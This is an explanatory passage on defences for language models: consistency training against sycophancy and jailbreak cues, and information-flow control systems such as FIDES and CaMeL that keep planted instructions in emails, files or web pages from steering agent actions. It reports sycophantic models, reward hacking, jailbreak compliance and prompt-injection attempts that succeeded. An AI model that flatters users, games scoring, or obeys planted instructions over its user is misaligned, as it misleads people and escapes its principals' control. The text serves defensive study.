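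Spreading the training cues over all four positions helps with cues at the end of the prompt, where BCT then removed 93% of the effect on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But on Llama the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%, and correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones on both models.

Even varied training prompts can miss a rare trigger like the one in function B, just as random tests can. Training would then leave the trigger in place.

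### The heads that carry the cue

In earlier work, Gupta and co-authors identified a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Some attend to the suggested letter, and others pass its influence on to the output. To test whether consistency training had disabled this route, Gupta and co-authors used questions where the cue still caused an error after training. At the answer position, they replaced the activations of seven heads in Gemma and three in Llama with those from the clean prompt.

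Replacing the chosen heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and method. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the original models, the chosen heads accounted for 82% of such errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama, so the route works much as it did before training.

ACT and AttCT seem to change the model mainly in earlier layers. Copying the trained attention weights from either of two blocks of layers before these heads into the original model reproduced 49–73% of the corrections, while copying those from the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. In the cases that ACT and AttCT fixed on Gemma, the heads that read the cue gave it about a fifth less attention. Where the cue still caused an error, their attention to it had hardly changed.

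Later training can also restore some of the cue's influence. After 125 steps of ordinary instruction training, the RMCT-trained Llama followed wrong suggestions 19% of the time, up from 4%. The original Llama's rate also rose, from 56% to 70%, so the increase isn't specific to models that have had consistency training. Developers should measure a model's resistance to cues again after any further training.

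### When the model starts out sycophantic

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues ensured this for jailbreaks by using only harmful requests that the model refused without a jailbreak. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. They trained models to confirm users' answers to simple arithmetic problems, which made the models confirm wrong answers too. They then applied consistency training.

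ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points, but this was not statistically significant because the direction varied too much between runs. Africa and Mani explain that the models' responses to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, so training reinforced the behaviour.

The outcome depended on the fault and the starting model. Both methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by about 50 points. Across the consistency methods tested, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in instruction-trained versions. The paper recommends reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

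Consistency training against one fault can also make another worse. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to teach Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. This worked, but the model's compliance with jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because it had learned to keep cooperating under pressure.

### Training for both resistance and acceptance

To teach a model when to change its answer, developers have to use a training signal that depends on whether it should. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) generated branching conversations in which two models argued about trivia questions. They scored each reply by whether it gave the right answer and how many right answers followed it. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples where the model was right to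 resist persuasion and where it was right to accept it.

In half of the test conversations, the model had to keep a right answer against a wrong challenge, and in the other half it had to give up a wrong answer for a right one. Average accuracy over three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9%. Training models only to resist challenges made them worse at accepting corrections, and vice versa.

A separate test with Llama 3.1 70B shows that measuring only whether a model sticks to its answers can mislead. When the user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after. Training only for resistance also produced steady answers, but accuracy was just 43.9% before the challenge and 43.5% after. These resistance-only figures are averages, and results differed widely between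 training runs.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that a model with balanced training tended to change its answer when it assigned a low probability to that answer and a high probability to the proposed one. How confidently the other side spoke mattered much less. Unlike consistency training, balanced training needs questions with known answers, which are hard to obtain for many subjects users ask for advice about.

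## Systems in which untrusted text cannot affect chosen actions

Software around a model can withhold a forbidden input while the model makes a decision, so the decision can't depend on that input, whatever the model's weights are. This is useful because no verifier can handle a large language model, and training a model to ignore a cue doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

For functions A, B and C, this would mean replacing the cue with a fixed value, such as 0, before computing the output. A and B then both equal e, and C equals e − w + 1/2, so all three satisfy non-interference exactly. B's rare trigger can no longer affect the output, even if nobody knew it was there. The method requires the cue to arrive separately from the inputs the model needs, as the emails an agent fetches arrive separately from the user's request.

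### Labels and checks

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as a program combines data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. In the simplest version, data is either trusted, like the user's request, or untrusted, like an email from outside. A result takes the label of its least trusted source. If a model reads the request and an email together, its whole response is labeled untrusted, even if the email made no difference. The rule is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used.

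Other labels protect secrets by listing who may read each document. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Before the agent calls a tool, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. In FIDES, the policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it is trusted. For a call that sends data out, the policy can also require that every recipient be permitted to read the data. The model's output cannot change the result of the check.

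### Summarising an inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Dana. If the model that chooses the actions read the emails, its later decisions would be untrusted and the check would block the message. FIDES therefore uses two models, following a design Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planner chooses the actions without seeing the emails, and an isolated model reads the emails but can't call tools.

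| Step | What happens | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planner reads the request and decides to fetch three emails | Decision trusted |
| Reading | The software stores the emails and shows the planner only a name for them | Emails untrusted, planner's context still trusted |
| Summarising | The isolated model writes a summary, which the software also stores under a name | Summary untrusted |
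| Sending | The planner calls the messaging tool, giving Dana as the recipient and the name of the summary as the text | Call and recipient trusted, text untrusted |

The policy for the messaging tool requires a trusted call and a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text, so the message goes out.

With different emails in the inbox, the planner would still have the same information when it chose each action. Let u be the request, q the emails, and a the agent's choice of tools and recipient. Then

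a(u, q) = a(u, q′) for all u, q and q′.

If the planner chooses partly at random, the equation applies to the probabilities of its choices. An untrusted email can make the summary misleading or empty, but it can't make the agent add a recipient, send a second message or delete a file.

Dana might not be permitted to read the emails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that lets a call send data out if the decision to make the call is trusted or if all the recipients are permitted to read the data. Here the policy allows sending the summary to Dana because the decision to send it comes from the user's own request.

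Other tasks require the planner to receive some information from the emails. If the user wants a calendar event whenever someone proposes a meeting, the software can restrict the isolated model's output to yes or no and pass only that to the planner. An email can then affect whether the agent creates an event, but it can't cause some other action. A policy should also limit the number of these outputs, because ten of them together could determine which of 1,024 plans the agent follows.

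### Permitting chosen flows

When an assistant has to summarize emails and send the summary to someone, exact non-interference cannot apply to everything it does, because the summary has to depend on the emails. A workable requirement therefore has to treat the two outputs separately, letting the emails affect the text of the message but not the choice of recipient.

Some tasks also need exceptions to the labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds: declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

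For the agent that has to book the cheapest flight listed on a web page, the isolated model could extract the prices, and ordinary code could find the lowest and endorse that choice. The page could still affect which of the listed flights the agent books, for example by causing the isolated model to misread a price, but it couldn't change the number of tickets or the passenger's name.

Exceptions can be broad or narrow. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted decision. The user can endorse the email once or approve ten separate actions. Endorsing the email is quicker, but the endorsement also covers anything in it that the user overlooked. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a release is valid only once, for one exact piece of data and one destination, but the system doesn't establish non-interference.

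### What each system proves

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which concerns direct flows of secret data into public places. It requires that running any sequence of steps the agent could follow on two data stores that differ only in their secrets leaves their public parts the same. The proof treats the model as deterministic and assumes correct labels. It doesn't cover what an observer could infer from which steps the agent chose. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive because it would essentially prevent an agent from making any public change after reading a secret.

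CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has the planner write a complete Python program before the agent reads any data. Untrusted data may then determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. CaMeL also checks the data that goes into each tool call against security policies. The guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents that give each other instructions.

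CaMeL's guarantee comes from its design and has no formal proof. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. For example, the tracking misses information that a program reveals by skipping a branch, and it doesn't cover the code that retries a failed program.

Their alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proof in Lean. The theorem allows for random responses and for runs that never finish, including runs that a failed policy check stops. Let P(o) be the probability that the agent finishes with trusted outcome o, and P′(o) the same probability after a change to the untrusted inputs. The theorem is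 equivalent to

Σ max(P(o), P′(o)) ≤ 1, summed over all trusted outcomes.

If the agent always finishes, each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the two sets must be identical. If it sometimes stops before finishing, they can differ slightly. For example, the theorem allows two outcomes to have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 with one set of emails and 0.4 and 0.5 with another, because the larger values for each outcome add up to 1. It rules out a change from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.6, because the larger values add up to 1.2.

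The proof holds however well or badly the model behaves, as long as its response probabilities depend only on the conversation and all data sources are part of the program. The policy is only as good as the developers' labels and checks. Endorsement weakens the guarantee about untrusted data, but a second theorem shows that it can't weaken the protection of secrets.

### The cost in completed tasks

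Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed these percentages of tasks:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

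The averages over the four settings are 84%, 42% and 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of the drop in performance is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy blocks payments based on an untrusted file.

Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 67% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on, while an agent written in LLMbda completed 75% with label tracking always on. These figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more. The LLMbda agent also enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and could endorse data in its plans. Without endorsement, its completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

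In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let the agent alternate between reading data and calling tools, and have the programming language enforce the policy on the code the agent writes. With policies on and 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.8, their system completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. In a harder test, they forced the parts of the agent that read data to obey any planted instructions. None of these instructions succeeded with policies on, but the agent completed only 40–48% of tasks, compared with 67–76% with policies off.

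A plan fixed in advance works badly when the right steps depend on what the agent finds. In *AgentDyn* (2026), CaMeL completed none of the changing tasks with any of four models. Computing costs for 17 computer-use tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) were $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates understate the benefit, because many agents without such guarantees need a person to approve every consequential action. With labels, only the calls that fail the policy need approval. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks.

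### Agents that remember or recover

An agent that keeps results between requests must keep their labels too. Otherwise, it could later treat a stored untrusted summary as trusted. In Girrens and Wang's *SPA* (2026), the planner sees only a description of each stored result. The software retrieves the contents, with their original label, when it carries out the plan. Before any tool runs, a checker follows the labels through every branch of the plan and rejects the plan if any action would break the policy.

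These checks reduced task completion from 53% to 29% on single requests and from 62.5% to 35% on sequences of requests. One reason may be that SPA sets a single trust threshold for all of a tool's inputs, so it can't enforce a policy like the one in the inbox example, which requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message.

Agents also need a way to continue after reading untrusted data. Labels in a conversation can only become more restrictive, so further reading never makes a blocked action permissible. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent create a temporary copy of itself to read the data. The original agent first fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number and one of three severity levels. The software checks that the copy's answer has this form, returns the answer to the original agent and discards the rest of the copy's conversation.

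They prove that nothing the copy reads changes the original agent's label while the copy is running, and that an approval for one call can't authorise another. They don't claim general non-interference. The answer can still be false, and whoever deploys the system must decide whether to trust it. On 20 simulated office workflows, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of runs. Without temporary copies it completed 56.5%, and without the software's suggestions for resolving blocked calls it completed 35%.

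### Cues and errors that labels miss

These systems treat everything the user writes as trusted. If a user asks a question and mentions a preferred answer, both have the same label and reach the model together, so information-flow control doesn't prevent sycophancy. The planner can also misunderstand a trusted request and choose the wrong recipient without any influence from untrusted text.

The guarantee for the inbox assistant doesn't cover the accuracy of the summary, so an untrusted email can still affect any decision Dana bases on it. A policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send a summary of untrusted emails.

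Wrong labels can invalidate the guarantee. If the software marks an outside document as trusted, actions based on it will pass the checks. Costa and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's planted instructions appeared in that kind of field. A company deploying an agent has no list of the instructions attackers will plant, so it can't label fields this way.

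Even correct labels record only where data came from, not whether it is true. Garby and colleagues ran their agent 1,296 times with planted instructions, which succeeded twice. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and someone had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the check would have blocked these payments, but also the ones the user wanted.
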